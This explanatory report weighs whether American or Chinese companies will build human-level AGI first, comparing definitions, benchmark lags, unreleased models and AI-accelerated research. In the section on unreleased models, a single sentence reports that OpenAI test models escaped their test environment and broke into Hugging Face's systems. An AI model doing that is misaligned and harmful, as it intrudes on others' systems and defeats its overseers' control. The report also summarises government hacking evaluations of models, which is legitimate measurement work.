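# Whether the United States, China or another country will build the first human-level AGI

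## What it would mean for a country to build AGI first

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that performs at human level across most intellectual tasks, not just one such as chess or translation. People disagree about whether anyone has built one yet, partly because their standards differ widely. Nearly all the serious attempts come from companies in the United States and China, so the question of who will build it first has become one about countries. At the end of 2026, American companies were ahead on most measures, by between a few weeks and eight months depending on how one counts.

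Many American politicians and executives think it matters enormously which country builds AGI first. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) trace this to a belief that AGI would bring a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. They think the belief is less well founded than it seems. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also questions it, and argues that a country that built AGI first would still have to turn it into wealth and power, which could fail.

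### Models, chips and lag

An AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights or parameters. To train a model, computers run it over huge amounts of text, images and practice problems, adjusting the weights a little each time so that its answers improve. This takes weeks or months on many chips. OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, used more than 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) at a site in Texas to train its GPT-6 Astra model, according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips per request, but a company with hundreds of millions of users needs many in total. The processing power used to train and run models is usually called compute.

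After training a model, a company decides who gets the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models private and sell access over the internet. Several Chinese companies publish theirs as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Outsiders can test an open-weight model the day it is released, but a company can keep a closed model internal for months before anyone else knows how good it is.

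A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached anywhere at the time. Researchers mostly compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. Suppose an American model scores 70% on a benchmark in January and the first Chinese model to score 70% arrives in July. The Chinese lag is then six months, however much the American score has risen since January. The lag may be longer or shorter at the next level of capability.

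### Definitions of AGI

The best-known definition of AGI is about paid work. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To meet that definition, an AI would have to be one that employers preferred to a person for almost any job. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, thinks we are clearly not there yet.

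The measurements support his view. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, worth $144,000 in all, and human judges compare each agent's work with what a paid professional delivered (The Decoder, *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*). The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by mid-2026 the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, did 15.8% of the projects at least as well as the professional. Less than eight months earlier, the top score was 2.5%, so this could change fast, and Anthropic has released stronger models since. But in November 2026 the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own office, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none met the standard Epoch expects of employees.

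Other researchers prefer to define AGI with a fixed set of tests. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper takes ten broad abilities from the psychology of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory, vision and speed, and makes each worth 10% of the score. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%. GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing but zero for storing new long-term memories. Only 100% counts as AGI, so a model that had full marks in everything else but couldn't store long-term memories would score 90% and not qualify.

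*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out an advantage of this approach, which is that psychologists chose the ten abilities beforehand, so nobody can quietly drop the awkward ones after seeing a result. It also notes that the battery doesn't test autonomous action. A system could presumably score 100% and still be unable to hold down a job.

ARC Prize, an organisation that designs puzzles for AI systems, instead defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its latest benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, tests models on unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when the software around it also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. In the second set-up, it needed fewer actions than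 the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still does not call Astra AGI, because the games, unlike the real world, have closed rules and fixed goals. It had warned from the start that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI.

Other definitions require AGI to match experts. A prediction-market question, *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*, requires performance at the level of a median professional in at least 95% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, without critical errors that a competent person would avoid. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum require a system at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, a much stricter standard that many capable workers would not meet.

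Some people with lenient definitions of AGI think it is already here. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February, seven months before Astra came out. After Astra's release, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, also declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Both men have a commercial interest in the claim. The consultancy Forrester had defined AGI a year in advance as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building its own tools. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* judges that Astra barely reaches the lowest of four stages, even though it doesn't retain what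 it learns after a session ends.

So the answer depends largely on the definition. Under a lenient one, an American company has already built AGI, but its win would be small, since Chinese companies are a few months behind and would presumably meet the same definition by the middle of 2027. Under a strict one, nobody has built AGI yet, and today's American lead of eight months or less has to last until somebody does. If that takes three more years, the lead has to last through several generations of models.

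The definition of AGI can affect who reaches it first, as well as when. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's model beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 97.6% to 87.8% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, but lost to it by 57.2% to 65.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning. Both companies are American, but if an American and a Chinese model were equally close, which country came first would depend on the definition.

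Nobody has the job of settling such disputes. The nearest thing, for some years, was a contract under which Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI, so the two companies needed a test. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows how that test changed, starting with the charter's wording. A 2023 agreement reportedly replaced this with systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit, and from October 2025 an independent expert panel was to check any declaration of AGI. In April 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced new terms under which OpenAI's payments no longer depend on its technological progress, and Willison concludes that the clause is dead. When a reporter asked Brockman in September whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's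 AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) takes this remark as a sign that AGI is now a marketing term. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called it "a very poorly defined term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

The plain meaning, human level across most intellectual tasks, is a stricter standard than Forrester's but much looser than one set by the best human in every field. Whether the models of December 2026 meet it is a judgement call. They are far better at mathematics than most people, but their results on ordinary paid work suggest that they don't meet it yet.

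### Built, announced and deployed

A laboratory has built AGI when a working system first performs at the required level. It announces AGI when it tells the public, and deploys it when people outside the laboratory can use it. These events can be months apart. OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety tests. It unveiled the model on September 3, 2026, gave it first to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying customers within days. Fried reported that even then the company reserved the model's strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

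It is hard to date when an AGI is built. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differ by 37 points because the same model was run with different surrounding software. Todd argues that getting this software right is a large part of the problem, and that nobody has AGI until someone has built it. On that view, the end of training is too early a date. Announcements can also be unclear. Brockman talked about an AGI era, but OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials, as Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* pointed out.

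A laboratory might keep its best system secret, for example, to allow more time for safety tests, to prevent rivals from copying it, or to use it for its own research. The public learned of some unreleased models in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models still in testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

If a company keeps its AGI secret, the wrong country may appear to have built it first. Suppose an American company builds AGI in January and keeps it in-house until September, while a Chinese company builds it in May and publishes the weights that month. From May to September, nearly everyone would wrongly say that China was first. The prediction-market question credits whoever reveals AGI first, which is sensible for settling bets but doesn't establish who built it first. CNAS warns that AGI's emergence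 may be neither discrete nor observable, in which case the true order might come out only years later, from company records or leaks. Mistaking who was first is a real possibility when the lead is a few months and companies hold models back for a few months.

### Which country a system belongs to

Governments do very little AGI development themselves. In The Wire China in 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke described the race to AGI as one between American companies and said China's leaders had yet to make AGI a national target. Saying that the United States or China is first therefore requires assigning a company's system to a country, which could be based on the company's owners, offices, chips or staff. These criteria usually indicate the same country.

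The most useful rule is that a system belongs to the country whose law governs its developer, because people who worry about which country is first mostly worry about which government could order the company to stop, hold the model back or hand it over. The developer is the company that controls the weights and decides what to do with them. If that company has a parent, the parent's home country counts. Home governments already shape models in smaller ways. Chinese developers, for example, make their models avoid certain political subjects to satisfy regulators. Calling a system American or Chinese in this sense doesn't mean that the government controls it.

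Google DeepMind is the most awkward case. Its founders started it in London in 2010, Google bought it in 2014, and Demis Hassabis still leads it from London, with large teams in California. British law covers the London staff and offices. But Alphabet, Google's American parent company, has the final say over the models, so the rule makes them American. Someone could reasonably object. The prediction-market question gives credit to whoever leads the research, regardless of who supplies the money and the machines, and on that principle there is a decent argument for calling a London-led system British. (The question itself avoids the problem by listing DeepMind, Google and Alphabet as a single contestant.)

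Suppose a Beijing company trains its model on rented chips in Malaysia. Malaysia could shut down the data centre, or the US government could pressure the chips' owner, and either might stop the training. Once training is finished, though, the company can copy the weights to Beijing, and it answers to Chinese law, so the system is Chinese.

By the same reasoning, a model trained in Abu Dhabi is American if an American company trains it and Emirati if an Emirati company does, even if both use the same building. The host government has physical access to the machines, and if it seized the American company's weights, it would also have AGI without having built it.

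The researchers' nationalities don't affect which country gets credit. American laboratories employ many researchers who were born in China, and a rule based on nationality would split credit for every large model among several countries. If companies from two countries build AGI together, credit should go to the one that leads the core research, as in the prediction-market question.

A company might take a foreign model with open weights and train it further until it reaches human level. Credit should probably go to that company, though this would overstate its contribution if the model was already close to human level.

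### The main laboratories in December 2026

The list of leading American AI developers is fairly settled. It includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the same week that OpenAI launched Astra. The Chinese list changes faster. The Wire China singled out DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu in 2025, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, also belongs on the list because of its size.

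| Laboratory | Country under the rule | Owner or origin | Main models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | Independent; Microsoft is a major shareholder | GPT |
| Anthropic | United States | Independent; former OpenAI staff founded it | Claude |
| Google DeepMind | United States | Alphabet | Gemini |
| Meta | United States | Owner of Facebook and Instagram | Muse |
| xAI | United States | SpaceX | Grok |
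| DeepSeek | China | Grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer | DeepSeek |
| Alibaba | China | E-commerce and cloud company | Qwen |
| Moonshot | China | Beijing start-up | Kimi |
| Zhipu | China | Grew out of Tsinghua University | GLM |
| ByteDance | China | Owner of TikTok | Doubao |

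## Test scores of American and Chinese models

American models have led Chinese ones on most broad tests since 2023, but researchers disagree about the size of the lead. One estimate puts DeepSeek V4 Pro 2.2 months behind, and another puts it eight months behind. The disagreement is partly about which tests to count and partly about how to convert scores into months.

### How test results become a measure of ability

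Benchmark percentages are hard to compare directly. Going from 90% to 95% on one test may take more skill than going from 30% to 50% on another, and when two models both score 96%, the test gives little indication of which is better. Researchers therefore combine many benchmarks into a single scale, usually with item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, based on which students answered which questions correctly.

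The US government's testing centre for AI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses the simplest version. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) treated AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions, and assumed that

chance of success = σ(θ − δ)

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

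Under the formula, a model's odds of success, meaning its chance of success divided by its chance of failure, are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities. CAISI sets the scale so that every additional 200 points triples the odds.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The difference of 460 points is 2.3 steps of 200, and 3 to the power of 2.3 is about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 had about 12.5 times the odds of solving any given task. If DeepSeek's model had an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. If DeepSeek's had a 10% chance, GPT-5.5 would have about 58%. (The tripling seems to be rounded. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the scale as 400 points for ten times the odds, which would make the ratio about 14.)

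This method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, but the gap between models varies by subject. DeepSeek V4 Pro tied with GPT-5.5 at 96% on one maths contest and came within three points of it on two others. On a set of hacking challenges, it scored 32% to GPT-5.5's 71%. The ratio of 12.5 is an average over subjects where the models are nearly equal and subjects where they are far apart.

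### How ability becomes months

Researchers need a history of scores to convert a gap in ability into months. Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It also uses item response theory, but with two numbers for each benchmark. The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that these are the benchmark's difficulty, which is the ability needed to score 50%, and its slope, which is how sharply scores rise with ability.

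Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released on November 6, 2025, scored 145.05 in a table from Epoch AI with data up to December 2025. The first American model to score at least as high was OpenAI's o3, released on April 16, 2025, with 146.76. Measured by the gap between their release dates, Kimi K2 Thinking was nearly seven months behind.

The other way is to convert the score gap into time. The best American model in early November, GPT-5 Pro, scored 150.34, which was 5.29 points more than Kimi. In a later analysis, Epoch AI found that the highest score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) came out. Dividing 5.29 by 14 gives 0.38 years, or about 4.5 months.

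The results differ because American progress was slow that summer. The top score rose by only 3.6 points in the almost six months between o3 and GPT-5 Pro, about half the usual pace. The look-back method includes all those slow months, while the trend method assumes the usual pace throughout. Neither method is wrong, but someone could choose between them to make the gap look smaller or larger.

Small corrections to the scores also change the lag. By September 2026, Epoch had raised Kimi K2 Thinking's score to 146.11 and revised o3's to 147.06. Epoch treats scores within one point of each other as equal, so on the new numbers Kimi had caught up with o3, and the first American model clearly ahead of it was o3-pro, released on June 10. A revision of about one point thus cut the lag by nearly two months, to 4.9 months.

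The gap between American and Chinese models also depends on the subject. In tests by CAISI (2025), the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking solved 56.2% of a set of software problems, while Anthropic's Opus 4, released more than five months earlier, solved 66.7%. But on one maths contest Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93.1%, slightly above GPT-5, which had come out three months before it.

### Estimates of the Chinese lag

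Epoch's best-known figure is that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. For each day, Epoch took the best Chinese model available and counted back to the last day when the leading American model was no better. The lag peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, and was four months at its shortest. Every frontier model in the period was American.

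Averaging the lag over days gives a higher figure than measuring it on release day. If a Chinese model is four months behind when it comes out, China is six months behind two months later, unless another Chinese company has released something better. Many of the lower estimates measure the lag only on release day.

Epoch AI also compared open-weight models with closed ones from January to late May 2026 and found that the open models lagged by an average of four months. Its rule for deciding when an open model had caught up was lenient. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the samples. If the open model's score had to be strictly higher, the lag would be six months. The average score gap was 8 points, which is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points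 a year.

According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's counterpart to CAISI, estimated in mid-2026 that models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the institute had estimated a lag of six to ten months.

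Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated that open models are 4.4 months behind closed ones. It used data from METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla fitted one curve to closed models and another to open ones, with data up to September 1, 2026. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer called the report partly advocacy, but Mozilla's estimate is close to Epoch's.

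CAISI estimates a longer lag. It judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, to be about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months older. In July it rated GLM-5.2 equal to GPT-5.2, which implies a lag of about six months. On hacking tasks alone, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

The shortest estimates of the lag mostly come from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and averages the results of several benchmarks. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb uses those scores to estimate a lag of 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 and 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the smallest on record. The table below shows the lags of three Chinese models on the different scales, in months at each model's release. The Epoch column uses the look-back method and the scores from September 2026.

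| Chinese model | Artificial Analysis | Epoch's index | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | 2.2 | 8.5 | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 3.4 | 6.9 | about 6 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 1.2 to 1.6 | 4.4 | hacking tests only |

For the two models that all three cover, CAISI and Epoch agree to within about a month, while Artificial Analysis differs from both. Scaling01 points out that coding and agent tasks (in which a model takes many steps with software tools) make up 58% of Artificial Analysis's index, and that the weights don't depend on how hard each benchmark is. He thinks the index is a reasonable measure of everyday usefulness but not of general ability. That seems right, and Epoch's index is probably the better guide for predicting who will reach AGI first.

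The size of the gap also depends on which Chinese model is compared. CAISI called DeepSeek V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which came out four days earlier, scored almost two points higher on Epoch's index and was only five months behind. So DeepSeek could be eight months behind in the spring of 2026 without China as a whole being that far behind.

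Estimates for open-weight models only roughly indicate China's position, because some open models are American, such as Meta's Llama and Amazon's Ergo, and some Chinese models are closed. For example, Alibaba sells Qwen3-Max only as an online service. Qwen3-Max came out six weeks before Kimi K2 Thinking and scored slightly higher in Epoch's older table. An open Alibaba model from July 2025 scored about the same, so a Chinese company had probably reached that level more than three months before Kimi K2 Thinking did.

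### The dispute over CAISI's tests

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI estimated a lag of eight months, and much of the difference between the two results comes from three tests that DeepSeek did not report. The first is the set of hacking challenges. The second is ARC-AGI-2, a collection of abstract puzzles, on which V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. The third is PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a software tool in a different programming language. V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

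CAISI wrote PortBench and keeps it private, so nobody outside CAISI can check that the tasks are fair or reproduce the result. CAISI is also part of the US Department of Commerce, which has an interest in American companies succeeding.

The weighting is also open to question. CAISI gives a fifth of the total to each of five subjects: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Only one of the nine benchmarks in its DeepSeek report covers hacking and only one covers abstract reasoning, so each of those counts for a fifth of the total. PortBench gets half of software engineering's share, or a tenth. DeepSeek did worst on these three benchmarks, which together make up half the total. A total based mostly on science and mathematics would have shown a much smaller gap.

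Another objection is about how CAISI runs the models. For its GLM-5.2 report, it downloaded the Chinese models to its own servers, but sent its questions, including private ones, to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services. This would matter only if an American company obtained the private questions and trained on them, and there is no evidence that one did.

CAISI also limits how much text a model may process on each task. It counts output tokens (words or pieces of words) in full, new input at 23% and total input at 2%, and it caps the weighted total at 1 million for PortBench and the hacking challenges. A model that needs more steps to reach the same answer may hit the cap before it finishes. Developers usually report scores at maximum effort, so their figures and CAISI's can both be accurate even when they differ. The developers' generous budgets may be the fairer test of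 who first builds a system that can do the work at all, but cost matters more in judging whose system is useful.

CAISI's published defence is mostly about procedure. CAISI says it committed to its overall set of benchmarks in advance and did not choose them by their results. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to show that it was running the model properly. For GLM-5.2's maths tests, it used a prompt from Z.ai, without which the scores would have been 5 to 10% lower. It gave American and Chinese models the same budgets and agent software.

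Fixing the tests in advance prevents cherry-picking, but it doesn't show that the tests were a fair selection. Agreement with outside results is better evidence that they were. DeepSeek V4 Pro still scores at the level of GPT-5 on Epoch's index, which doesn't include PortBench. The hacking challenges that DeepSeek did badly on are public. *How far behind are open models?*, a study of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

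Epoch also thinks that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores. If so, private tests are more accurate. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag looks about right for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but it is too long for China as a whole, because V4 Pro wasn't China's best model.

### User votes and Stanford's AI Index

The 2026 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, an annual statistical review, put the American lead at just 2.7% and reported that the lead had changed hands since early 2025. Epoch, by contrast, found that every frontier model over much of the same period was American. Both findings can be right, because Stanford's comparison uses votes on Arena, a website where people type in a request, see answers from two unnamed models and pick the one they prefer.

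Arena turns the votes into ratings with almost the same formula as CAISI's, with a rival model in place of the task. The chance that users prefer model A to model B is σ(θA − θB). Because this depends only on the difference between ratings, which have no natural zero, "2.7%" is an odd way to express the gap. If the top rating is about 1,500, then 2.7% is about 40 points. On a scale where 400 points means ten times the odds, the leader would win about 56% of votes against the runner-up.

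Votes also tend to understate differences in ability. If someone asks for a polite email, both models will write a good one, and the vote depends on style. A model that can solve much harder problems gains votes for this only if users bring such problems and can tell which answer is correct. When ratings are this close, a new release from either country can take first place, so the Arena lead could pass between the countries even if no Chinese model were ever the most capable.

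Arena scores do show larger changes. Tunguz (2026) charts the best open and closed models on Arena from 2023 and finds that they scored about the same for nearly a year after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Closed models then regained the lead with GPT-5.2 and Fable 5.

### Kimi K3

On July 16, 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and was the largest open-weight model so far. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and by scaling01's count, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Those three American models were between one and seven weeks old. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page lists a score of 42.0 for K3 on SWE-Marathon, a test of long software projects, and 40.0 for the best of the five other models compared.

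Outside rankings seemed to confirm this. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model* reported that K3 came first in a ranking of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps), where Moonshot's previous model had been 18th. Judges preferred K3's work about 76% of the time, compared with roughly 58% for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index. Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3* described it as on par with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 across many benchmarks. Demand was so high that Moonshot temporarily stopped taking new subscribers.

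In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi estimated that K3 was at least four months behind the leading American models, and most likely six. He objected that the Axios headline "China just erased America's AI lead" rested only on user votes on Arena. Those votes varied by category, and K3 was ninth in general text and writing. He also noted that K3's benchmark scores came from runs at maximum effort, which typically used many more tokens than Fable or GPT-5.6 Sol needed in similar tests.

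Scaling01 noted that 24 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot reported tested vision or agent tasks. None tested hacking, biology, chemistry or serious mathematics. When Epoch ran K3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. Scaling01 concluded that K3 had roughly caught up in coding but not overall.

Epoch's later scores support him. K3 scored 157.33 points. The first American model to score higher was GPT-5.4 Pro, released on March 5, so K3 was 4.4 months behind at release. The trend method gives the same answer this time, because K3 was 5.15 points behind Fable 5. But the 4.4-month estimate is imprecise. Epoch's 90% confidence interval for K3's score runs from 154.74 to 159.70, and K3 would have been about seven months behind at the bottom of that range and less than three months behind at the top.

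K3 did much worse on the hacking tests. A week after the announcement, the British and American institutes published a joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026). In one test, ExploitBench, a model tries to build attacks that exploit 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. The most serious attacks let the attacker run any code on the target computer. K3 achieved this for none of the flaws, while the best models achieved it for 20 on average.

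ExploitBench also gives credit for partial progress, such as causing a crash. With partial credit included, K3 scored 32.2% and the leading model scored 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The article suggests that distillation (training on another model's outputs) may explain why K3 looked so much better on other tests.

The institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network in a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the most capable closed models did so in six or seven.

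These results are preliminary. The institutes could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot was hosting K3, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability comes from ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no defenders and contained a planted route through it. The institutes switched off the American models' outer safeguards so that refusals wouldn't lower the scores. That was fair for a test of ability, and K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

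Hacking is only one skill, and a country could presumably build AGI without being the best at it. But these tests require a model to work through a long series of dependent steps, and Moonshot had not advertised any results on them. They are good evidence that K3 was less general than its launch scores implied, though not that it was far behind at everything.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

The lag has shortened in most series. The British estimate fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. On the Artificial Analysis scores, the lag was almost 10 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and has since been roughly 2–3.5 months. *How far behind are open models?* is an exception, as it found that the lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1.

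The lag in months can shrink while the difference in ability grows. In May 2024, DeepSeek-V2 was 14 months behind on Epoch's index but only 3 points below the best American model. In July 2026, Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind and 5 points below. American models were improving by about 6 points a year in the earlier period and by 14 in the later one, so each month of lag now represents more than twice as much progress. The lag in months still matters more than the difference in points for judging who will reach a fixed level first.

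Scaling01 distinguishes the backward lag, which is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, from the forward lag, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. People usually care about the forward lag, which has to be forecast. He projected that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, launched in April 2026, in March 2027. That forward lag of 11 months, with a range of about 9 to 14, is roughly twice the backward lag he calculated for K3.

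Forecasts of when Chinese models will overtake American ones depend heavily on which test scores they use. With Artificial Analysis scores, scaling01's trend lines show Chinese models moving ahead in late 2027, but with Epoch's scores the lines never cross. In Mozilla's curves, the length of task that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months, in the summer of 2027. All of these forecasts are based on simple curves fitted to a small number of models, and one strong release can change them a lot.

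The engineer Sebastian Raschka measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by counting the days between the release of a model's weights and the release of the first closed model with at least the same score. He uses a fixed version of the Artificial Analysis scale so that changes to the index don't distort comparisons over time. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026), he found that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored level with Claude Fable 5.1 and was 64 days behind at release, compared with 95 days for Kimi K3.

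Chinese models lag less on that scale than on Epoch's, on which K3 was more than four months behind. If K3.1 Pro's lag differs between the two scales by the same proportion as K3's, it would be about three months behind on Epoch's, but this is only a rough guess. K3.1 Pro is also newer than any model in the CAISI reports, and it might lag further on the private tests, where earlier Chinese models did worse. On December 3, K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, with 337 points on Raschka's scale compared with 368 for Claude Fable 5.2, and its lag had grown to 93 days.

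## Unreleased models and AI-run research inside the laboratories

Laboratories hold models back for weeks or months and never release some of them, so the real American lead could be larger or smaller than public tests suggest. It could also be growing, because AI now does part of the research that produces the next model.

### How holding models back changes the lag

If two models are equally capable, the lag between the dates when their developers finished them is

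real lag = public lag + American delay − Chinese delay

where each delay is the time from finishing a model to releasing it. Suppose a Chinese model comes out four months after an equally good American one. If the American company held its model for three months and the Chinese company held its own for one, the real lag is six months. If both held their models for three months, the public figure of four months is right.

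OpenAI's Astra provides some evidence about the delay between American laboratories building a model and unveiling it. On August 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten mathematical problems that had each been open for at least ten years. Quartz (2026) described the model as still awaiting public release. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version found the solutions at a cost of roughly $2,000. OpenAI unveiled Astra on September 3, so it had a very strong version at least 33 days earlier. The true delay was probably longer, since people also had to prepare the manuscripts before the announcement, although the August version may not have been the final one.

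Anthropic has kept some models unreleased for longer. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company finished training three models, known publicly as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October 2026. All three were still unreleased when the research group METR described them on November 5, by which time Model 2 was more than three months old.

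Anthropic meant to keep Model 2 for internal use only, so it would never appear in a public comparison, but it doesn't seem to have been far ahead of Claude Mythos 5. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it scored only 1.5 points higher on Anthropic's capability index, or about a month of progress. He suspects the score understates its lead, because Anthropic built the model for its own work and may not have tried to give it many general skills.

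These dates cover only the American half of the formula. An American delay of one to three months would add that much to the lag only if Chinese companies released their models the day they finished them, which is unlikely because any company has to do some testing before launch. The correction is therefore probably smaller than the American delay, but nobody can calculate it without equally good dates for Chinese models. A Chinese company could also have a better model in-house than any it sells.

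On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported that month. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) says that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check.

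A ranking of the two countries by released models that week would have left this model out. But the manuscripts cover one subject, and OpenAI chose what to publish, so they aren't enough to estimate a Chinese lag in months. Someone would also have to give the same 4,000 problems to Chinese models.

### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they put in the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, held about 15 interviews, and reviewed data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They also saw scores for unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave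 it free use of its models for the work.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

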